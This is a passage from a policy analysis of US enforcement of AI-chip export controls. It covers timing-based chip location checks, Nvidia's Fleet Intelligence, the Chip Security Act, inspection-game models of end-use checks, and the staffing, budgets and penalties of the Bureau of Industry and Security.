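The smaller error figures also depend on assumptions about the network. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, which summarizes a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, assumes a delay of 0.03 ms per kilometer, about six times that of light in fiber. At that rate, a 6 ms round trip means the chip is within 100 km. But a smuggler with a private fiber line that avoids ordinary congestion could reply in the same time from nearly 600 km away, which is the physical limit for fiber. If the owner might cheat,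 600 km is the safer figure.

### The key, the servers and the reply

The result is reliable only if nobody has copied the chip's key. If a smuggler extracts the key and puts it in an ordinary computer in Johor, that computer can sign the challenges in 3 ms while the chip works in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and report up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

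The landmarks must also be trustworthy and well protected from tampering, because someone who controls a landmark can change the times it records. A landmark inside China would locate chips there more precisely, but Chinese agents could get to it more easily.

Finally, the system must prevent anyone from replacing the chip's reply with another. Most AI chips can't connect to the internet directly, so a general-purpose processor in the same server handles the messages. That processor should only pass on what the AI chip has signed. If it can sign replies itself, the landmark's measurement gives the distance to the processor and shows little about where the AI chip is.

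Researchers disagree about how soon a system could meet these conditions. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years for location checks, and judges that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware (the software built into the chip) is probably too weak, so a secure version might need new chips. The estimates differ partly because they reflect different aims. A firmware update could catch careless smugglers soon, but stopping a well-funded government that has the chip in its own laboratory is much harder. IAPS compares an imperfect system to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

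### What a quick reply leaves out

A 3 ms reply from Johor shows roughly where the chip is, but not who is using it or what it is computing. The result would be the same if a Chinese company were renting the chip over the internet, so the check does not help enforce the November 2026 limits on rented computing power.

A chip can't reply to a location check while it is in a box. The servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme went to China in unmarked boxes, so a landmark would have received no replies from them on the way. A missing reply is evidence only if BIS knows which chips should be answering. For this reason, IAPS recommends a central register that lists each chip, its owner and its approved location. BIS could also set a date by which a delivered chip must come online. An owner might miss the date because its building is unfinished, but a warehouse of non-working replicas could never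 meet it.

Location checks are also much less useful for chips that BIS has licensed for China. For an H200 in Shanghai, BIS would want to know whether the buyer had moved it to a military laboratory across the city, and an error of 100 km is far too large to show this. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, so there may be few new ones to check. Location checks don't work for the cheap chips in Russian missiles, which have no comparable system for signing messages over a network.

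### Nvidia's software

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that uses the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers to estimate which country the chip is in. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the software's accuracy as comparable to that of other internet-based services. Customers could choose whether to install it, according to TechInformed.

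The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, and Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers that fail to comply.

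Customers install an open-source program on their servers to send readings from the chips to a service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool supports three generations of chips but cryptographically confirms the identity of only the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the tool apparently relies on readings from a server that the customer controls, which is weak evidence if the customer is the suspect. Nvidia also hasn't explained how it will establish location during a BIS audit, or when the requirement will take effect.

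The 100,000 chips are a poor measure of how much smuggling the tool would catch, because using it was voluntary until November and smugglers had no reason to. The new requirement is more useful because it covers companies that would never have volunteered, but it leaves out buyers that are not neoclouds, such as the Indian drug company that shipped servers to Russia.

Nvidia is also checking its own sales. It could lose customers if it reports diversion, although it could lose much more if it hides diversion and investigators find out. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by running some landmarks itself or by hiring another company to run them.

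### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, days after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment.

The committee's text of the Chip Security Act allows methods other than location tracking, although supporters present it as a location-tracking law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a chip security mechanism, which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as well as software, firmware and hardware. The Commerce Department would choose among about four options and would have a year after the bill becomes law to require one, up from 180 days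 in the 2025 version. The department could also waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a data center could prepare for each audit. The objection is sound, but the Commerce Department could make the audits unannounced when it writes the rules.

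The Chip Security Act was not yet law as of December 4, 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, and Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the last necessary approval on December 3, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act will very probably become law, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. But Congress had not yet released the final text, and the deadline and the list of options could still change.

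The same package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and the Match Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. In May 2026 the Senate passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that it would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. Insiders can reveal who is secretly renting chips, which location checks cannot do.

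*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress moved faster in November after a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. It also reports that Huang resigned and returned to the job 11 days later.

### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

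Foster's account alone is weak evidence, because he supports the bill and nobody has confirmed the conversation. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is much stronger evidence, because a company can't easily argue that location software is impossible while making its foreign customers install it. The industry's complaint about testing is still reasonable, since BIS would need to know the error rate before it punished an owner for a slow reply.

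Cost is a weaker objection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that firmware development would cost less than $1 million and landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over 100,000 chips, the landmarks would cost $25 to $125 per chip per year, while a single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. IAPS's 2024 estimate was much lower, at less than $1 million to set up the system and run it for several years. The newer estimate is higher mostly because it assumes more landmarks and a higher price for each. Even if it is ten times too low, the system would be cheap for the industry.

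### The backdoor dispute

In 2025 Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, hidden ways for outsiders to access them. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China had raised security concerns. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or "kill switches", which would let someone disable them remotely. Transformer reports that the American tracking bill seems to have contributed to Beijing's suspicion.

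A timing check reveals a chip's approximate distance from a landmark. It doesn't require access to the data the chip is processing or a way to shut the chip down remotely. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act doesn't require remote shutdown either.

A foreign government that buys thousands of American chips could still reasonably fear that a later law would require them to pass a location check to operate. IAPS discusses disabling or slowing chips whose location an official can't verify, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that need regular authorization to keep running. But a manufacturer that can update a chip's firmware could already add such a feature, so refusing location checks would give the customer little protection.

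The commercial version of this objection is that tracking chips will drive buyers to Huawei. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that location checks would let the United States export more, because BIS could approve sales it now refuses for fear of smuggling. That is plausible for a Malaysian data center with no Chinese customers, but only if BIS offers easier licenses in return for tracking. Otherwise, buyers gain nothing from tracking and have one more reason to buy elsewhere.

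### Remote checks and visits

A physical visit and a timing check find different things.

| | Timing check | Physical visit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few million dollars a year for a whole network, if the estimates are right | Staff time and travel for every site |
| Frequency | Daily, or more often | Occasional, and many sites get none |
| Consent | The owner must keep the chip online and let the messages through | The company must agree, and in China so must the government |
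| What it can detect | Chips that have moved far away or stopped replying | Empty servers, replicas, false papers and unsuitable buildings |
| What it misses | Users, workloads and chips that are off or in transit | Anything that changes after the visit, and often hidden users |

In the invented Malaysian example, where the operator had emptied 8 of 64 servers, a timing check of all 512 chips would get no reply from 64 of them. The operator could say that those chips were under repair, so an officer might still have to visit, but the officer would know which servers to open.

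Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the methods, with timing checks running continuously and inspectors following up on anything odd. They also suggest live video tours in which an auditor tells the staff where to point the camera. The tours are cheaper than visits but easier to fake, partly because AI can now generate convincing video in real time.

Avellar and Grunewald propose asking an owner to send a particular chip, chosen at random by serial number, to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would examine the chip and return it. This could catch a smuggler who had copied a chip's key to a computer in Johor, because the computer could sign messages with the key but the smuggler would still be unable to produce the chip. Data centers already remove chips to replace faulty ones, and Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips in which about 0.45 percent needed replacement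 each year.

The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a replica. In China, a company may need the same permission to hand over a chip that it needs to host an American officer. The method would be easier to try in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting. A missed deadline there would give BIS a specific chip to ask about.

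## How many checks are enough

In fiscal 2024 BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment verification, or roughly one in 10,000. Checks this rare would worry a smuggler much more if they were aimed at the right shipments than if they were random.

### Coverage, detection and deterrence

Coverage is the share of relevant shipments that officers check. Detection is the chance that BIS discovers a violation that has happened. Deterrence is the effect of checks on people who would otherwise have broken the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants to deter illegal activity and, if it happens anyway, to detect it with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible.

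BIS could have high coverage but poor detection if its officers visited every buyer but read only the labels on the boxes. It could also catch many smugglers but deter few if the penalties were small. A low number of bad results can mean either that the checks are deterring violations or that officers are missing them.

### A network with 500 shipments

Suppose BIS picks each shipment independently, meaning that picking or skipping one doesn't change the chance for the next. If p is the chance of a check on any one shipment and a network makes n shipments, then:

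chance of at least one check = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of a check on each shipment | 50 shipments | 500 shipments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 percent | 5 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 percent | 39 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 39 percent | 99 percent |

If BIS checks one in 10,000 exports at random, a network that makes 500 shipments has about a 5 percent chance of being checked even once. To raise that chance to 50 percent by random selection, BIS would have needed about 2,500 verifications in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, 14 times as many as it selected.

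Targeting requires far fewer checks. If specialists can make each of the network's shipments 100 times more likely to be checked, the chance of at least one check rises to about 99 percent. A network with only 50 shipments would have about a 39 percent chance of being checked, so it would more likely than not escape. Small networks can also do a lot of harm, since 50 consignments of AI servers may be worth far more than 500 boxes of cheap chips.

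With 174 verifications, BIS can give at most 17,400 shipments, or about 1 percent of the exports, a one-in-100 chance of being checked. Targeting on this scale therefore works only if specialists can narrow the trade down to that 1 percent and the network's shipments are in it.

Treating shipments as independent is also generous. Shipments from one network tend to look alike, so specialists will probably find all of them suspicious or none. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that specialists recognize the network's pattern, which makes its shipments 100 times likelier to be picked, and that otherwise its shipments face only the ordinary rate. The chance that at least one of 500 shipments is picked is then about 52 percent, not 99. Smugglers can also push their odds of being picked below the ordinary rate by describing AI processors as something dull, as Alan Hao Hsu did.

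A check can also miss a violation. If an officer recognizes diversion in half of the visits that ought to reveal it, the 39 percent chance for the small network falls to about 22 percent. Detection depends partly on who makes the visit. In a review of firearms exports, GAO found that BIS had no guidance on keeping embassy staff's trade promotion separate from their checks, so it couldn't be reasonably sure that these staff were qualified and impartial.

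Detection can also come late. If each shipment has a 1 in 100 chance of being checked, the first check comes, on average, at about the hundredth shipment. A post-shipment verification takes place weeks or months after that shipment arrives.

### When smuggling stops paying

In the simplest model, a smuggler goes ahead only if:

gain > chance of being caught × penalty

The penalty here is everything the smuggler loses by being caught, including fines, seized goods, lost customers and time in prison. Suppose the 500-shipment network expects to earn $5 million and any check would catch it. If the chance of being caught is 5 percent, the penalty has to be worth about $100 million to make smuggling unprofitable. At 99 percent, a little over $5 million is enough.

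In this model, doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of being caught, and costs much less than hiring officers. This is more or less the Trump administration's case for larger fines. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that too many businesses used to see export controls as "a cost of doing business". The model predicts this attitude when a company expects to be caught occasionally and to pay little.

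Larger fines deter companies like Applied Materials and Bosch, which have money to lose and want to keep trading with the United States. They have little effect on a shell company with no assets, whose owner won't pay a fine of any size. The chances of being caught and of being arrested matter much more to such smugglers.

The chance in the formula covers every way of being caught, including tips, bank reports and customs seizures, so a calculation based only on end-use checks understates the risk. It is also the smuggler's own estimate, and a smuggler who has never heard of anyone getting a visit may act as if the chance were zero.

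### What inspection games add

Smugglers can also adapt to the way BIS chooses its visits. Problems like this are the subject of a branch of game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the field to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s. Von Stengel (2014) describes the typical problem as an inspector with limited resources who has to verify that someone is obeying the law when that person has an incentive to break it. Other applications include tax audits and fare evasion.

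One early version, by Melvin Dresher, gives the inspector a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. To see why the timing matters, suppose an officer can visit a warehouse only once over a two-month period. The owner can smuggle once, in either month, and will know whether the officer has already visited. Smuggling earns the owner $1 million if the officer doesn't come that month and costs the owner $9 million if the officer does.

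- If the officer always goes in the first month, the owner waits and smuggles in the second.
- If the officer always goes in the second month, the owner smuggles in the first.
- If the officer tosses a coin, the owner does best to wait. Half the time the visit is over by the second month and the owner earns $1 million, and otherwise the owner does nothing, for an average of $500,000.
- If the officer goes in the first month with a probability of 1 in 11, the owner earns about $91,000 on average in either month.

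The last plan is the officer's best. It is random but usually holds the visit back, because an officer who has used the only visit can no longer threaten one. Von Stengel shows that in a more general game, where the violator can act several times, an inspector who commits to the right random strategy can induce legal behavior "as long as inspections remain".

The Sentinel trips are years apart, so after the agents fly home, a trading company can be fairly sure that nobody will come back soon. Two short trips at unpredictable times would probably deter more than one long one, even if the total number of checks stayed the same.

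Smugglers can read the published red flags, so if BIS checks only shipments that show one, a smuggler who avoids them all will never be checked. Picking some shipments at random would remove that certainty. But BIS usually gives notice of a visit, and in China the Ministry of Commerce has to agree to a date, so even a company picked at random may know about the visit in advance.

### The dispute over a number

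In its May 2026 audit of Russia-related checks, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check to keep the risk of violations acceptably low. BIS refused. In a letter to the auditors, Kessler argued that the level depends on the administration's changing priorities and on whether officers can get access. He also wrote that "an arbitrary number" would push staff to "rush through end-use checks to meet a metric".

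The auditors had written that officers check less than 1 percent of all exported items, and that this gave no assurance that the checks were reducing the threat. Kessler also objected to using total exports as the base, saying that most exports are outside BIS's jurisdiction and many of the rest, such as farm products, don't merit a national security check.

Kessler is right about the base. If only a tenth of the exports to China and Hong Kong were of concern, the 174 verifications would cover about one relevant shipment in 1,000, and the chance of a random check on a 500-shipment network would be about 39 percent instead of 5. But nobody can do this calculation properly until BIS says how many relevant shipments there are, which is part of what the auditors asked it to find out. His objection is a good reason to use a better base in the assessment, but it doesn't justify skipping the assessment.

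The objection about haste is more serious. Only an unfavorable result creates follow-up work for the specialist, so a quota would tempt people to pick easy visits to well-known companies. BIS already had trouble keeping complete files and adding names to its Watch List, and more checks without more staff could make that worse.

However, BIS already works to a target of this kind. According to its *Annual Performance Report* (2024), the U.S. Department of Commerce promised to increase end-use checks by 25 percent by September 30, 2025. The auditors made the same point in reply to Kessler. A mid-2000s planning document from the department listed "number of end-use checks completed" as a measure of performance. A target for all checks rewards haste more than a target for high-risk ones would, because officers can meet it with checks anywhere.

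The target doesn't seem to have led to a surge in checks, at least at first. BIS completed more than 1,500 checks in fiscal 2023 and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), a little over 1,440 the next year.

The same budget document also undercuts BIS's refusal. It called the number of officers abroad "far too few" and asked Congress for more, but BIS can't know it has too few officers without some idea of how many checks it needs. GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs each year as part of its budget request.

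The auditors never said how much risk is acceptable. That is a policy decision, and the number of checks needed depends heavily on it. Suppose BIS counts 10,000 high-risk shipments a year and wants an 80 percent chance of checking at least one shipment from any network that accounts for 50 of them. Picking at random within that group, it would need about 320 checks, more than a fifth of all the checks it did worldwide in fiscal 2024. If officers recognize diversion only half the time, an 80 percent chance of catching the network would require about 630. Officials may decide that this is too expensive, but they would know how much risk they were accepting.

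The auditors have the stronger argument. A result like this needn't become a quota, because BIS could use it to plan staffing and still judge officers by the quality of their reports. BIS would also have to plan for refused visits, since it may complete fewer checks than it selects, as happened with the 23 forgotten verifications in China and Hong Kong.

### Why the bad-result rate can't be scaled up

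Almost 20 percent of the Russia-related checks were non-favorable, but specialists chose shipments that looked suspicious, so that rate does not apply to the trade as a whole.

Suppose 10,000 of a million shipments look suspicious, and 20 percent of those are bad. If 0.1 percent of the others are bad, there are about 3,000 bad shipments in all, or 0.3 percent. If 1 percent of the others are bad, the total is about 11,900, and more than four-fifths of the bad shipments did not look suspicious. BIS's targeted checks would find the same 20 percent rate in both cases, and applying that rate to all shipments would give 200,000 bad ones.

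Unfavorable rates from targeted checks can also change for reasons that have little to do with smuggling. The State Department's Blue Lantern program, which checks arms sales, uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to help choose its cases. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that 27 percent of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavorable. In South and Central Asia the rate rose from 16.7 percent to 50 percent in a year, while in Europe it fell from 41.4 percent to 22 percent. Only about 16 of the roughly 390 checks the program began that year, or 4 percent, were in South and Central Asia, so a few cases can change the region's rate substantially.

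The two departments' rates aren't comparable with each other either. Refusal to cooperate was the most common reason for an unfavorable finding in Blue Lantern, with 55 cases, and BIS would rate most of those as unverified.

### Measuring whether checks work

The auditors concluded that BIS has "no real ability to measure how successfully end-use checks contribute" to compliance, partly because its case-management system can't analyze trends. The number of completed checks measures only how much work officers have done.

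BIS could learn much more by reserving some checks for randomly chosen shipments and targeting the rest. The random sample would be more useful if it came from a narrow group, such as AI servers sold in Southeast Asia, because diversion is probably so rare across all exports that hundreds of random visits might find none. If officers checked 300 random shipments from the narrow group and found nothing wrong, BIS could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the group would fail the same check.

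Comparing the random sample with the targeted checks would also show how well specialists choose which checks to make. If 20 percent of the targeted checks and 2 percent of the random ones had bad results, targeting would find problems ten times as often as random selection. If the two rates were about the same, BIS could select checks at random and save the specialists' time.

Three hundred checks is about a fifth of a year's work, and most of them would be on honest companies. BIS could spread the sample over several years, but the answer would come later. In China, the ministry might also refuse visits to companies that nobody suspects, or allow visits only to companies it is sure will pass, and then the sample would no longer be random.

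Random sampling would still miss any diversion that officers fail to detect. A warehouse of convincing replicas would pass in both groups. BIS could estimate how often this happens by sending a second officer, with less notice, to some of the companies that passed. It could also count how many companies with favorable ratings later appeared in an indictment or on the Entity List, which would require no travel.

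## Staff, money and penalties since 2022

A random sample of 300 checks would be a heavy burden for BIS because about a dozen people abroad make most of its visits. Their number hardly changed between 2022 and 2025, while BIS tightened controls on Russia and advanced chips. Congress then gave BIS more money for fiscal 2026, and the number of overseas positions has since doubled.

### The yearly figures

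Fiscal years end in September, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Fiscal year | Budget (millions) | Enforcement positions | Staff abroad | Checks completed | Entity List additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $133 | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 | $163 | – | 12 in 10 places | – | – |
| 2023 | about $191 | – | 12 in 10 places | 1,509 | 465 |
| 2024 | $191 | 247 | 12 in 10 places | about 1,440 | – |
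| 2025 | $191 | – | 12 | 1,840 | more than 114 |
| 2026 | $235 | 299 | 25 | – | 29 |

The budgets up to 2024 come from GAO. Those for 2021 and 2023 assume that funding did not change between 2023 and 2024. The 2022 figure includes $22 million that Congress added because of the war in Ukraine. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives a 2026 budget of $235 million, which Miller & Chevalier report was an increase of $44 million.

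The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 2,988 checks in BIS's case-management system for fiscal 2022 and 2023 combined. Subtracting the 1,509 for 2023 leaves 1,479 for 2022, but the number actually carried out is probably lower, because the system can include checks that never took place.

BIS has added fewer names to the Entity List even as its enforcement staff has grown. It made all 29 of its fiscal 2026 additions in October 2025, shortly before it suspended the Affiliates Rule during trade negotiations with China. The negotiations are a more likely reason for the drop than a shortage of staff, because BIS had more money in fiscal 2026.

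### Where the new positions went

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in December 2024 that BIS's budget for its core export control work had stayed essentially flat since 2010 after inflation. According to GAO, BIS's total budget grew by 52 percent after inflation between 2013 and 2024. Both can be true because a large part of the growth went to work other than export controls.

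Of the 182 positions BIS gained over those years, 104 went to a new office that protects American communications and technology supply chains. One of its main projects is keeping Chinese and Russian software out of American cars. GAO's comparison also starts from a low point, because Congress had taken back $8.2 million of BIS's 2013 budget.

Export Enforcement, the half of BIS that runs end-use checks, grew from 171 positions to 247. Its checks rose from 1,033 in 2013 to 1,509 in 2023, so BIS still made about six checks a year for each enforcement position. Export Administration, which handles licenses, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. It processed almost 38,000 license applications in 2023, 53 percent more than a decade earlier.

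BIS used some of the Ukraine money to create 57 temporary positions, then moved 56 of the people in them into permanent jobs that were already vacant. The money therefore added less lasting capacity than 57 new permanent positions would have. Even after those moves, 52 of BIS's 585 positions were empty at the end of fiscal 2024.

### A dozen people abroad

In 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers in Germany, Finland, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China, and an analyst in Canada. It opened three of these ten posts in 2022.

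The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its annual report. Officers abroad made about 88 percent of them, or roughly 1,600, which is about three a week for each officer. Each check involves arranging a date, reading the shipping papers, traveling and writing a report.

The number of checks was 28 percent higher than in 2024, with almost the same number of officers. BIS may have planned its trips better, or officers may have spent less time at each site. The share of bad ratings would help distinguish between these explanations, but BIS's summary of the year's checks doesn't include it.

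If Sentinel teams made all the other checks, they would have needed only seven to nine weeks of travel at their usual pace of 25 to 30 checks a week. The Sentinel Program has no budget line of its own, so BIS has to find the money elsewhere. The Ukraine supplement paid for extra trips to countries that Russia uses for diversion, but BIS couldn't spend it on checks related to China, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

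Language is another constraint. The subcommittee cites a January 2024 House review in which a former BIS official recalled that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin. This is one person's recollection, and the period is unspecified. At a Chinese data center, an officer who could not read Chinese would need an interpreter to review contracts and customer accounts.

Only 54 of the 1,840 checks came before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-license check. That rate of checking seems very low. One reason is that many of the riskiest shipments, such as AI servers bound for Malaysia before November 2026, needed no license. BIS can now visit such buyers before shipment, if it has the staff.

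### Hiring in 2026 and the request for 2027

For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for $303 million for BIS, $112 million more than it had. According to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), Kessler said the money would pay for nearly 200 agents in the United States and raise the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported that a House appropriations bill supported a large increase. Congress eventually gave BIS an increase of $44 million, about 39 percent of the increase requested.

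BIS seems to have made overseas posts a high priority. In July 2026 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the enforcement unit had 299 positions, 25 of them abroad. Some of these positions may still be empty. At the 9 percent vacancy rate across BIS in 2024, about 27 of the 299 would be empty.

BIS also had "significant personnel turnover" in the first year and a half of the administration, according to Miller & Chevalier, which thinks that the turnover and a long government shutdown slowed licensing and BIS's contact with exporters. BIS's figures show that the average application took only slightly longer, 62 days in 2025 compared with 60 in 2024. But BIS's supervisors also blamed turnover for their failure to nominate suspicious companies to the Unverified List, which processing times don't measure.

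The request for fiscal 2027 is much larger:

- The whole budget would rise from $235 million to $450 million.
- The enforcement unit's share would rise from $122 million to $301 million.
- Enforcement positions would rise from 299 to 669, including 65 abroad.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more agents, 57 people to develop leads and help with cases, 38 engineers and 40 officers abroad. The 40 officers are probably among the 290 agents, because otherwise the agents, officers and people developing leads would total 387, more than the 370 new enforcement positions.

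If 65 officers each worked at the 2025 pace, they could make roughly 9,000 checks a year. The actual number would be lower, since new officers need time to learn the job and China's Ministry of Commerce would still decide how many visits to allow. BIS would also need more people to choose the checks and follow up on them.

The request has little reasoning behind it. Kessler testified that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", which literally means at least 30,000 people. GAO asked BIS for the analysis behind a March 2024 staffing proposal, but BIS did not provide the model it said it had used. BIS made a five-year plan in 2016 but stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials couldn't confirm what had happened to the plan because the people who worked on it had left.

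BIS needs more officers than it had in 2024, whatever the right total is. Officials told the Senate subcommittee's staff that they would make significantly more checks if they could hire more people abroad. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) has urged Congress to fund the 2027 increase. But if BIS more than doubles its enforcement staff in a year without a workforce plan, it could easily put people in the wrong places.

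### Searching with old software

The eight specialists who chose the Russia-related checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 had millions of shipping records to search, largely by hand. New specialists sometimes lacked the clearance to search certain export systems and worked from spreadsheets that colleagues had prepared.

The subcommittee's staff watched BIS demonstrate its software in August 2024. The core systems date from 2006. In the licensing system, a user can search for only one company at a time, and some fields need an exact match, so a search for "Inc." can miss a company recorded as "Incorporated". To get a complete list, several analysts run overlapping searches, export the results to Excel and compare their spreadsheets. The system that stores end-use checks can't search the text inside documents and doesn't accept Excel files.

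A smuggler diverting chips can register the same business under slightly different names, and a misplaced period can be enough to hide a front company.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2022 that BIS staff estimated they spent about 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analyzing it. If better software cut the share spent searching to 60 percent, the time for analysis would double without any hiring. The staff's estimate may be exaggerated, but even a smaller improvement would be valuable.

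BIS officials told the subcommittee that modernization would cost $100 million, either at once or as $25 million a year for four years. For 2025, BIS asked Congress for only $3.5 million to begin the work, according to GAO.

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review license applications, but they can't easily see everything BIS knows. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, sends them to the other departments through a classified one and keeps its reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website. Energy Department officials said they don't always know that a report on a buyer exists. Officials sometimes recommend denying a license just to start a dispute, which forces everyone to share their information.

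BIS has also removed license conditions without consulting the departments that wanted them. Defense officials identified seven such licenses. BIS said it eventually imposed the conditions on two of them and removed conditions from the other five because they repeated the exporter's assurances or didn't apply to the sale. That may be true, but an officer who later visits the buyer checks whether it is complying with the license, and may not look for breaches of a removed condition.

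### The $324 million year

BIS reports total penalties of about $324 million in calendar 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. It calls this an 18-fold increase, although the rounded figures give a factor of about 20. The 2025 total consists of $108 million in civil penalties, which BIS imposes itself, and $216 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution.

Cadence Design Systems, an American company that sells chip design software, agreed to a civil penalty of $95 million, which is 88 percent of the $108 million civil total for 2025. The other civil penalties came to about $13 million, slightly more than the $10 million in 2024. BIS gives $108 million as the total for both calendar and fiscal 2025, which share only nine months, so it may have used one year's figure for the other.

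Two cases account for about 90 percent of the $171 million in criminal payments in fiscal 2025. BIS's list of convictions for the year includes a criminal fine of about $78 million for Cadence and a fraud case over helicopter parts sent to the Philippines, in which one defendant forfeited $70 million and received 405 months in prison. The charges in the fraud case included aircraft fraud and employing unlicensed mechanics.

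Cadence's civil penalty and criminal fine add up to $173 million, but that total probably counts some money twice. Miller & Chevalier put the company's combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million. The most likely reason for the difference is that the authorities credited some payments against each other.

Without Cadence and the helicopter case, penalties in 2025 were about $75 million, more than four times the 2024 total. This comparison understates the increase because it removes the largest cases from 2025 but not from 2024. Penalties rose a lot, but the $324 million figure is a poor measure of how much more BIS was doing.

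The list of convictions also shows that chips are a small part of BIS's work. Of the 63 defendants it names, 28 were in cases about guns, gun parts or ammunition, many of them going to Mexico. Three cases concerned drug smuggling, including one in which a defendant sent drones to Mexico. Eleven involved Russia. Only two concerned chipmaking or chip design for listed Chinese organizations, and in one the defendant received four months in prison and a $5,000 fine.

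The gun cases are legitimate export enforcement, since the State Department transferred control of many firearms exports to Commerce in 2020. But the total number of convictions is a poor measure of how well BIS polices AI chips.

### Cadence and Applied Materials

BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" that its customer Central South CAD Center was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Cadence's lawyers noticed the warning signs and worked to drop the customer, but the company then exported to another organization associated with it. Cadence admitted to 61 violations and pleaded guilty to conspiracy.

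The Cadence settlement marks a change in how BIS uses its powers. In 2024 BIS acknowledged to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it had never charged a company with a "knowing" violation on the ground that the company was aware of a high probability of one. Under the settlement, a company can pay a large penalty for failing to follow up on what its own lawyers found.

The next large penalty came in February 2026, when Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping chipmaking equipment to SMIC without licenses. Kharon (2026), a firm that researches sanctions risks, reports that Applied moved the final assembly of its machines to South Korea because it feared a licensing delay could put $1 billion a year in business at risk.

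BIS imposed the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions, so the shipments were worth about $126 million. For a seller, the effect of such a penalty depends on its profit margin:

chance of being caught that makes the sale unprofitable = profit margin ÷ 2

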